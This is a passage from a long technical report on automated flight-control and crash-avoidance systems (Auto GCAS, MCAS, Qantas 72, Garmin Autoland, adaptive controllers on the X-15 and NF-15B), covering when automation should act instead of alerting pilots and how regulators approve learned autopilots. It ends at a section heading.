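Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

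The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the ground. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, the recovery starts when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, and ends as soon as the aircraft will clear it. The manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot can override it. Pilots learn this manoeuvre in training, which helps explain why they view the system favourably.

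Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the priorities of the ground collision avoidance system's designers as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", in that order, so the system's purpose comes last. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on a false attitude could pull the aircraft into the ground. If it can't establish that a collision is imminent, it does nothing. Pilots would turn off a system that kept interrupting them, and repeated unneeded pull-ups could distract or disorient them.

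The designers therefore made Auto GCAS wait until after the moment when a pilot would normally pull up. An invented example shows why the delay is useful. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle γ, and the pilot pulls *n* times the force of gravity *g*, the height needed to level off is roughly:

height = *v*² · (1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1) · *g*)

In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, an aircraft needs about 137 metres of height to recover with a 5 g pull and about 273 metres with a gentler 3 g pull. It loses 100 metres of height every second, so a pilot who plans the gentler pull must begin about 1.4 seconds before the last moment for the 5 g recovery. A pilot who still hasn't pulled by that last moment has probably not noticed the ground. An autopilot that waits until then loses little in this case because the 5 g recovery still works, and it avoids interrupting the dives that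 pilots intended in nearly all cases.

The count of lives saved has changed little in recent years. An earlier Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Hobbs and Li give 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same numbers as a minimum. These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and each depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is easy in some cases, such as one Lockheed Martin describes in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and came round while the system was already rolling the wings level.

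A list of saves also leaves out unneeded recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 went more than eight years without a ground collision of this type after installation. This is stronger evidence because it counts failures too. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also install the system.

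For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during Auto-GCAS's first year in service. The pilots generally accepted the system, and news of its first saves increased their trust. But that trust may be fragile. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot predicted that most pilots would switch the system off after one mistake. They add that people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, and lose confidence quickly when it errs.

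The design does not transfer easily to other aircraft. An F-16 has enough thrust to climb away from almost anything, but a transport or small civil aircraft may have to turn. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives such aircraft at least three recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Nuisance activations are also harder to avoid when normal flying takes an aircraft close to the ground. In an evaluation of one version for small civil aircraft, more than 30 percent of flights included an unnecessary activation, and the problem was worst around airports.

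### MCAS: one sensor and an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, the engine casings produced extra lift that made it too easy to pull the nose up further. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

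Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators describes the sequence:

1. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning of a stall. Messages also told the crew that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.
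3. The captain stopped it with the electric trim switch on his control column, which moves the tail. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could act again, and it did.
4. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections.
5. The nose-down movements accumulated and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault with a third pilot in the cockpit. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta.

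After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of this procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cutout switches on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast with its tail far out of position, and the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Flight data show that the electric trim came back on and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS pushed the nose down, but objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately address the crew's handling of speed and trim.

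During certification, Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a class of failure for which a single sensor can be acceptable. The classification relied on an assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. At low speed MCAS moved the tail 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees. The tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees if a pilot reacted in four seconds, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took ten.

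A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, a design that relied on one sensor would not have been enough.

Designers of most cockpit systems assume how quickly pilots will react. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), gives the usual figures for collision advisories as 5 seconds to begin the first manoeuvre and 2.5 seconds to respond if the system then strengthens or reverses its instruction. The radar studies of TCAS found that pilots are often slower, even though a voice tells them exactly what to do. MCAS gave no such message, so the Lion Air captain had to work out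 why the nose was pitching down while the column shook and other alerts competed for his attention.

The pilot reacted repeatedly, so a slow first response does not explain the crash. He countered each push without identifying its cause, and Boeing's assessment did not allow for a crew continuing to do this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator without the false sensor reading that would have produced the other alerts. The test pilots therefore faced one clear problem instead of the several that the airline crews faced at once.

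Regulators and Boeing changed both the system and the rules. MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. A US law of December 2020 called for safety assessments based on realistic pilot response times. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on airliner systems, which now states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition. The new wording would not have stopped the original MCAS by itself, because it applies only after someone has recognised that a failure could be catastrophic. An engineer who assumes that pilots react faster than they really do could still classify such a failure as less serious.

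### Qantas Flight 72: how false readings passed the filter

The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three angle-of-attack readings and software written to reject false ones. It was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief bursts of wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received false warnings of a stall and excessive speed. About two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply down.

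The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the pitch-down to the way the flight control computers handled these bursts. The computers normally used the average of the first two readings. If one of these departed too far from the others, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a reading for the rest of the flight only if it stayed wrong for more than a second. This worked for a single burst and for a lasting fault, but two short bursts at the wrong interval could defeat it:

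| Time | First reading | What the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | About 2 degrees | The average, about 2 degrees |
| 0 seconds | Jumps to 50.6 degrees | The last good average, held for 1.2 seconds |
| Less than 1 second | Returns to about 2 degrees | The held value; the reading was not wrong long enough for rejection |
| 1.2 seconds | A second burst, again 50.6 degrees | The new average, about 26 degrees |

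When the holding period ended, the computers accepted the current average without checking it again. An angle of 26 degrees would mean a deep stall, so the aircraft's protection functions moved the elevators to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first this had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to an airfield at Learmonth.

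The ATSB found that the faulty unit had sometimes labelled altitude data as angle of attack. The aircraft's altitude, read as an angle, produced the value of 50.6. The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the fault.

Two of the three readings were correct throughout. A filter that always used the middle value would have kept sending about 2 degrees to the protection functions. So more sensors don't help unless the software combines their readings properly. Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose the flaw, since the ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

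For a learned autopilot, the case is a warning that the simple, trusted parts around the network can fail. The A330's filter did the same job as the input manager in F3269, the run-time assurance standard. Engineers had developed it as conventional software for a certified airliner, but it still passed a false value in a sequence they had not foreseen.

### Garmin Autoland: conscious pilots and a false message

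Garmin Autoland takes over when a pilot can't fly. It chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, lands the aircraft and stops on the runway. According to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026), regulators first certified it in May 2020, and more than 15 models of small aircraft and business jet now carry it. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure.

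The first use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air with no passengers from Aspen to another airport in Colorado. The cabin lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet, and they put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and began to broadcast.

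The system broadcast a synthetic voice message to controllers and other aircraft, announcing a "pilot incapacitation" and giving the aircraft's position, the runway and the time to landing, which was 19 minutes in one recorded message. Both pilots were conscious. The system had measured a loss of cabin pressure, but nothing on board had confirmed that the pilots were incapacitated.

The pilots had difficulty correcting it. Another pilot nearby heard one of them on the emergency frequency, speaking through a mask and reporting the loss of pressure, but only for a couple of calls. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* describes a recording in which a third party explains to the crew that they can't change frequency unless they cancel Autoland. The designers locked the radios on purpose, presumably with an unconscious pilot in mind. The FAA told Good Morning America that the pilot had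 lost communication with air traffic control. The locked radios probably caused at least part of that loss.

The airport's controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. He cleared it to land on any runway in case someone could hear him, closed the airport to other traffic, and told a waiting pilot that he didn't know when it would reopen. This was a sensible response to the message, but it was more disruptive than two conscious pilots with a working radio would have needed.

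Chris Townsley, who heads the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the crew had decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, and were ready to take over. He cited cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The last reason matters most for the design of such systems, because the pilots could not take back the radio to correct the message without also giving up the automatic flying. AvBrief found pilots about evenly divided between those who would have switched Autoland off once the masks were on and those who saw it as one more tool for the crew. The crew had not spoken publicly at that point.

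Autoland's decision to engage is easier to defend than its message. A person short of oxygen can lose judgement without noticing, so a system that waited for the pilots to ask for help might act too late. But a single successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, it was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. Most of the evidence for Autoland still comes from Garmin's tests.

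### When is acting better than waiting?

Suppose a system estimates that the probability of real danger is *p*. If it acts and there is no danger, it causes harm Lw. If it doesn't act and the danger is real, the harm is Lm. The expected harm of acting is (1 − *p*) · Lw, and the expected harm of not acting is *p* · Lm. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means:

*p* > Lw / (Lw + Lm)

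If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong action, the threshold for acting is about 0.1 percent, the same as for alerts. Such a low threshold seems to favour acting early and often, but Auto GCAS acts late and rarely. One reason is that the rule compares acting now with never acting, while Auto GCAS can wait another second to check whether the pilot pulls up. It also has to act on the same pilot many times over a career, and each unneeded recovery makes the pilot more likely to turn it off.

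The rule also treats Lw as a fixed number, although the harm of a wrong action depends on what the crew does next. If the direct harm is *d*, the chance that the crew fails to regain control is *q*, and the harm of a crash is *C*, then:

Lw = *d* + *q* · *C*

The table uses invented values, with *d* at 1 and both *C* and Lm at 1,000.

| Chance that a wrong action leads to a crash (*q*) | Lw | Act only if the probability of danger exceeds |
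|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 11 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 101 | 9% |
| 50% | 501 | 33% |

A designer who assumes that pilots will always cope is using the first row. The last row is closer to what happened with MCAS, because two of the three crews known to have faced a false activation in service crashed. Three crews are too few to estimate *q* precisely, but enough to show that it was not close to zero.

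The calculation also depends on *p*. MCAS in effect treated a high reading as certain danger. Suppose that in a million flight hours, a 737 MAX reached a dangerous angle of attack once with the flaps up and the autopilot off, while a faulty sensor falsely reported one five times. Only one activation in six would be justified, so *p* would be 17 percent. The system should still act on such a reading if *q* is 10 percent, but not if *q* is 50 percent. The decision depends on an assumption about pilots that the system cannot check in flight. Comparing two sensors removes most of the problem, because both would have to fail in the same way to cause a false activation.

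The system should also treat the crew's reaction as evidence. If a pilot keeps trimming the nose up while the system keeps pushing it down, the pilot has probably noticed something the sensor missed, and the estimate of *p* should fall each time this happens. The original MCAS ignored this evidence and reset after every correction. A disoriented pilot may also fight a correct recovery, so a designer can't treat every objection as proof that the system is wrong, but 20 objections in a few minutes should carry some weight.

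Early detection makes the choice harder. Auto GCAS has a high *p* because it acts late, when few innocent explanations remain. A learned system that predicts trouble a minute ahead inherently has a lower *p*, and the crew still has time to respond. The system could use that minute to alert the pilots, and act automatically only when waiting any longer would make recovery impossible.

### Alert, act with an override, or act without one

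| | Alert only | Act, with an easy override | Act, with no override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, crew unable to respond | Crash | Recovery | Recovery |
| Real danger, crew able to respond | Depends on how fast and how well they respond | Recovery, unless they wrongly cancel it | Recovery |
| No danger | A distraction | The crew must recognise the error and stop the action | The crew can't stop the action |
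| Closest example | A terrain warning | Auto GCAS, Garmin Autoland | The protections on Flight 72 |

The original MCAS is hard to place in this table. Pilots could in principle override it, since the trim switch interrupted it and the cutout switches stopped it. But a pilot who doesn't know what is moving the tail may not find the right switch in time. An override is easy only if the crew can tell that the system is acting, know how to stop it, and have enough time to do so, and if the system then stays off.

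Whether acting is better than alerting depends on how often crews fail to respond properly to a real danger and how often they lose control after an unneeded manoeuvre. Suppose a system triggers 100 times, 20 of the dangers are real, and pilots who receive an alert fail to respond properly to 30 percent of those 20. Alerting then results in six crashes. Acting automatically prevents those six, but the crew must cope with an unneeded manoeuvre on the other 80 occasions. Acting is worse if they lose control in more than six of the 80, or 7.5 percent. If the pilot is unconscious, an alert fails every time, so the argument for automatic action is strongest for Auto GCAS and for Autoland's original purpose.

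Pilots' unions accept automatic action under certain conditions. IFALPA, their international federation, set out its conditions after European regulators approved an Airbus A380 function that lets the autopilot fly collision advisories. It wants a warning before any automatic change of flight path, and the right for pilots to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. It also wants the function switched off below 1,500 feet to prevent nuisance activations during take-off and landing. These conditions suit a collision advisory, which usually leaves pilots several seconds to respond. A system that acts at the last moment can warn pilots only just before it acts, as Auto GCAS does with two marks that move towards each other on the pilot's display.

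The Air Line Pilots Association, a union of over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, is more concerned about where such systems lead. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that automation should support pilots and will never be a substitute for having two of them on the flight deck. The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but Flight 72 gives its argument some support. The crew had to judge which of many warnings to believe, then land with a computer that might pitch the nose down again.

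Developers point to pilots' failures. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents. That figure doesn't account for the accidents pilots prevent, which leave few records. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, provides a better argument. It studied linking TCAS to the autopilot on all equipped aircraft types because pilots often do not respond to advisories as the system's designers expected. In that case, there is measured evidence of pilots' shortcomings, and the autopilot has a precise manoeuvre to fly.

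Researchers' support tends to depend on the design. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires a system both to avoid unneeded manoeuvres and to "do no harm". It argues that most published collision-avoidance methods can't simply be reused for Auto GCAS, because their designers did not consider these criteria. Kochenderfer, who worked on ACAS X, told CNN that AI-assisted systems are a promising way to improve safety but that the industry has "a long way to go" in making them robust and earning trust.

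Who is responsible depends on the system's design. If the system only gives an alert, the pilots are responsible for how they respond, and the manufacturer is responsible if the alert was wrong, late or unclear. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Townsley relied on that rule when he defended his crew's choice to leave Autoland engaged.

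The same rule still applies when the pilot has an override, since the pilot could have cancelled the action. Holding a pilot to this is reasonable only if the override was easy in the sense described above. The Lion Air crew had never been told that MCAS existed, and in practice the blame shifted to the manufacturer. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over MCAS, and it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

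If pilots can't override the system, they can't fairly be held responsible for the manoeuvre. Responsibility falls on the company that designed the system, the regulator that approved it and the airline that chose to fly with it. They would need to show afterwards why the system acted. The ATSB could explain the dive on Flight 72 because engineers had written down every step of the filter, including the 1.2-second holding period. If a neural network had commanded the same dive, investigators could replay the recorded inputs and reproduce the command, but they would find no written rule to explain it.

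## May an autopilot keep learning after it is approved?

If an autopilot's network kept learning in flight, investigators would have to recover the parameters it had at the time of an accident before they could replay its decisions. Regulators would have a similar problem before any accident, because the controller in flight would differ from the one they tested.

The main reason to allow online learning anyway is that developers cannot train a controller for every way a wing or tail might break. A controller that measures how the damaged aircraft responds, and adjusts its parameters until the response is close to normal, could keep the aircraft flyable even if it had no earlier example of that damage.

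The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in 2024, separates "learned AI" (frozen models), which stays under the designer's direct control, from "learning AI" (online learning), which adapts while in operation. The agency wants a different safety method for each. Urban Air Mobility News quotes it as saying that developers can assure the safety of learned AI during design and validation. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and weaken its original safety case.

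### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work, and then glided back to land. The third of the three built had an adaptive control system, the Honeywell MH-96, which changed its own settings in flight without a neural network or training data.

The most important setting was the gain, which determines how far a control surface moves for a given error. The gain must be higher in thin air than in dense air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system found the right value by raising the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, then adjusting it to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

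This often worked well. During re-entry the system damped the aircraft's motion earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s did. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not control it unaided.

However, a large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation that the system relied on. When that happened, the gain rose too far. The control surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second, so they fell behind the commands, and the resulting oscillation sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all of the surfaces' available movement.

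Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

1. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Managers had not required environmental tests of this equipment.
2. The aircraft's heading drifted, and after the highest point of the flight it entered a spin.
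3. About 30 seconds later it came out of the spin, but into a steep inverted dive.
4. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.
5. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also identify a confusing cockpit display and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The adaptive system broke up the aircraft after it had come out of its spin, although the system did not start the accident. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control.

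*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal flight accident until then involving an aerospace vehicle with adaptive control, but few such vehicles had flown. The MH-96 had completed 64 flights without a loss before the accident. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as 4.6 percent of flights.

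### The NF-15B: better in pitch, worse in roll

In 2006 NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with the desired one, and three small networks added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the method. Each correction was a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the system updated the weights 80 times a second:

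Δ*W* = −*G* · (*U* · *B* + *L* · |*U*| · *W*) · d*t*

Here *W* is a weight, *B* its input and *U* the remaining error. *G* sets the speed of learning, and the term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero so it does not grow without limit.

In a simplified example, a damaged tail produces half the normal response, and the network adds *w* times the pilot's command, where *w* is the network's weight. The response is then 0.5 · (1 + *w*) times normal. A weight of 1 restores it fully, but if the designers limit the weight to 0.5, the response reaches only 75 percent of normal.

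The NF-15B had such limits, as well as dead zones, which stopped the networks from learning from small errors. The engineers set each dead zone at 120 percent of the errors they saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

To simulate a failure, the flight computer locked the left half of the movable tail. Pulling the stick then produced half the normal pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With no failure, both gave it a 2 for precise flying. Their ratings with the failure were:

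| Tail locked at | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with the networks on. In one of his tests, the networks reduced the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30 percent. But his rating for the first failure had already improved from 5 to 3 without them, apparently because he had learned to move the stick diagonally.

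In two of Pilot B's three tests, the aircraft developed a serious pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the swings worse. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch network. That weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 would have corrected this, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it too sensitive.

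The aircraft handled almost identically in all three failures without the networks, but with them its handling depended on who had been flying, because each pilot's movements had produced different network weights. Tests with Pilot A alone would have missed the oscillation. Emami and colleagues report that later changes to the inputs, dead zones and weight updates brought significant improvements before the programme ended in 2009.

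### What a stability proof guarantees

Engineers responded to such experiences by designing adaptive controllers with provable stability. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* attributes this change to hard lessons about trading stability against performance. A typical proof shows that the error stays within some bound. An invented example illustrates the main idea.

Suppose damage pushes the nose up with an acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. Let *e* be the error in pitch rate and *w* the correction learned so far:

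d*e*/d*t* = −2*e* + (10 − *w*)

d*w*/d*t* = γ · *e*

The term −2*e* is ordinary feedback, and γ is the speed of learning. (With a single constant correction, this is the same as the integral term of a PID controller. A network learns several weights on changing inputs.) Now combine the two remaining errors into one quantity:

*V* = *e*² + (10 − *w*)² / γ

Substituting the first two equations gives d*V*/d*t* = −4*e*², which is never positive, so *V* never rises. *V* starts at 100/γ, with *e* and *w* both zero, so the error never exceeds 10/√γ.

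Faster learning appears to be safer, since a higher γ gives a tighter bound. But the proof assumes that each correction takes effect immediately. The last column shows how long a delay in the learned correction the system can tolerate before its oscillations grow:

| Learning speed γ | Guaranteed maximum error with no delay | Delay at which oscillations begin to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 degrees per second | 2.7 seconds |
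| 10 | 3.2 degrees per second | 0.21 seconds |
| 100 | 1 degree per second | 0.02 seconds |

With a delay of a tenth of a second, only the fastest of the two settings, middle and fastest, is unstable. During the delay, the error persists, so the controller keeps adding to a correction that is already large enough. The nose then swings too far the other way, and this repeats in reverse. Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can also drive the control surfaces to their limits and excite motions that the designer's model omits, such as structural bending.

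The bound has other conditions. If gusts add a disturbance of up to *D*, the proof shows *V* falling only while the error is larger than *D*/2. The damage must also be of a kind that the network's weights can represent, and the control surfaces must have enough movement left to correct it. The 10 in 10/√γ is the size of the damage, which nobody knows in advance, so an engineer can prove that the error will stay bounded without knowing whether the bound is 1 degree per second or more than the wings can withstand. This kind of proof also does not normally include a pilot who reacts to the aircraft's motion, as Pilot B did.

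Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames the 1967 crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust" controller, one that works only while conditions stay close to those assumed. That explanation omits the crash's other causes. The page also reports, without giving results, that the US Air Force Test Pilot School later validated a much more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois.

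### Reinforcement learning in flight

Guarantees are harder to obtain for reinforcement learning. In their 2026 book, Emami and colleagues describe a surge of controllers that use it, but write that methods without a model of the aircraft have often lacked a solid mathematical basis for stability. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research completed in 2024, describes great potential for autonomous flight control but uncertainty about how to certify it.

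Learning by trial is also dangerous in a real aircraft, because the controller has to make a different control movement to find out whether it works better. A bad trial that would be harmless in a simulator could cause a crash. The X-62A's developers changed its agents between flights, when they could check a new version before anyone flew with it.

A frozen model can provide part of the same benefit. The developer simulates different damage in every training run and gives the network the last few seconds of commands and aircraft responses as inputs. The network can then respond differently to a damaged tail than to an intact one, even though its parameters no longer change. Under the FAA's definition, such a model would be learned AI, and the tests done before approval would still apply. It may fail on damage unlike any in the simulator.

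### Freezing, retraining or limiting the changes

| | Frozen model | Retraining with new approval | Pre-agreed limits on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must test | One controller | Each new version | Every controller that the limits allow |
| Help for an aircraft with new damage | Only if training carries over | None on that flight, perhaps on later ones | Possibly immediate, if the limits permit learning in flight |
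| Main weakness | Known faults remain | An update can introduce new faults | Safe limits are hard to find |

A model frozen after approval is the easiest to assure, but new routes, engines or sensors can still give it inputs unlike its training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring for this drift in service and overseeing any retraining. It also finds that practical guidance for this stage remains vague or depends on processes run by developers and operators.

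Limits agreed in advance could avoid repeated approvals. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts a similar arrangement for AI in medical devices, in which a manufacturer's first application describes planned changes and how it will test them. This suits updates that engineers can test on the ground, but is much harder to apply to a controller that changes in flight. On the NF-15B, all of Pilot B's weights were within their limits when the aircraft began to oscillate, so the limits allowed a bad combination. The three networks had 23 weights between them. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each would mean testing more than 8 million combinations, and the dangerous ones might lie between those values. A trusted fallback could contain some of these failures, but it would also need to work on the damaged aircraft.

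### How retraining can repair one response and damage another

Retraining an autopilot on data from a whole fleet avoids learning in the air, but the same weights handle many situations, so changing them for one can affect the others. For example, retraining for stalls could change how the autopilot responds to windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. The aircraft loses speed in both, but the autopilot must lower the nose in a stall, while in a windshear near the ground it should normally raise the nose and add full power.

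Suppose a very simple network calculates the change in pitch, in degrees, as:

*u* = *w*₁ · *a* + *w*₂ · *s*

Here *a* is how far the angle of attack is above normal and *s* is the loss of speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the stall, *a* and *s* are both 1. In the windshear, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 1. The fleet's records show that the autopilot recovers too weakly from stalls, so the developer retrains it:

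| Version | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Stall (correct: −10) | Windshear (correct: +10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −20 | 14 | −6 | +10 |
| Retrained on the stall only | −22 | 12 | −10 | +7.6 |
| Retrained on both | −25 | 15 | −10 | +10 |

Standard training on the stall alone lowers both weights equally, which corrects the stall response but weakens the windshear response by almost a quarter. Including the windshear case in the new training prevents that loss. Even then, the command changes from −20 to −25 in a third situation that nobody considered, when the angle of attack is high and the aircraft has lost no speed.

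A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. For an autopilot, the developer would keep a library of simulated emergencies and fly both versions through each one in a closed loop. The test should record margins as well as passes, because a new version that clears the ground by 20 feet passes even if the old one cleared it by 200. The developer must also keep some cases out of the retraining, since a network may do well on the cases it was trained on and badly on similar ones.

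The library has to be large. If an update breaks the autopilot's response to 1 percent of windshears, a library with ten windshear cases has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, while one with 300 has about a 95 percent chance. Adaptive stress testing can find more cases for the library. For a small network, formal verification could prove that the update changes the command by no more than, say, 1 degree in any situation it was not meant to affect.

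## What do regulators require of a learned autopilot?

Even after a retrained autopilot passes its developer's regression tests, a regulator must approve the new version before airliners can fly with it. Neither Europe nor the United States appears to have a binding rule for learned flight-control software. Applicants must meet the general rules for aircraft systems and agree with the regulator, project by project, on what evidence it will accept.

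The general rules set a result and mostly leave the method open. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, for example, however the engineers built the system. Regulators then publish methods they accept for showing this. A manufacturer that follows DO-178C doesn't have to defend DO-178C itself, but one that trains a network has no equivalent to follow. EASA has made a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and gives interim guidance in its Concept Paper on AI. The FAA has its AI roadmap, and a joint committee of engineers is writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their status in autumn 2026 was:

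| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| General rules for aircraft systems | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act | In force, with many duties postponed | Reaches aircraft through aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | None yet |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Planned | None yet |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a particular project |
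| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | A plan, not a rule |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Apparently unpublished | None until a regulator accepts it |

### EASA's levels

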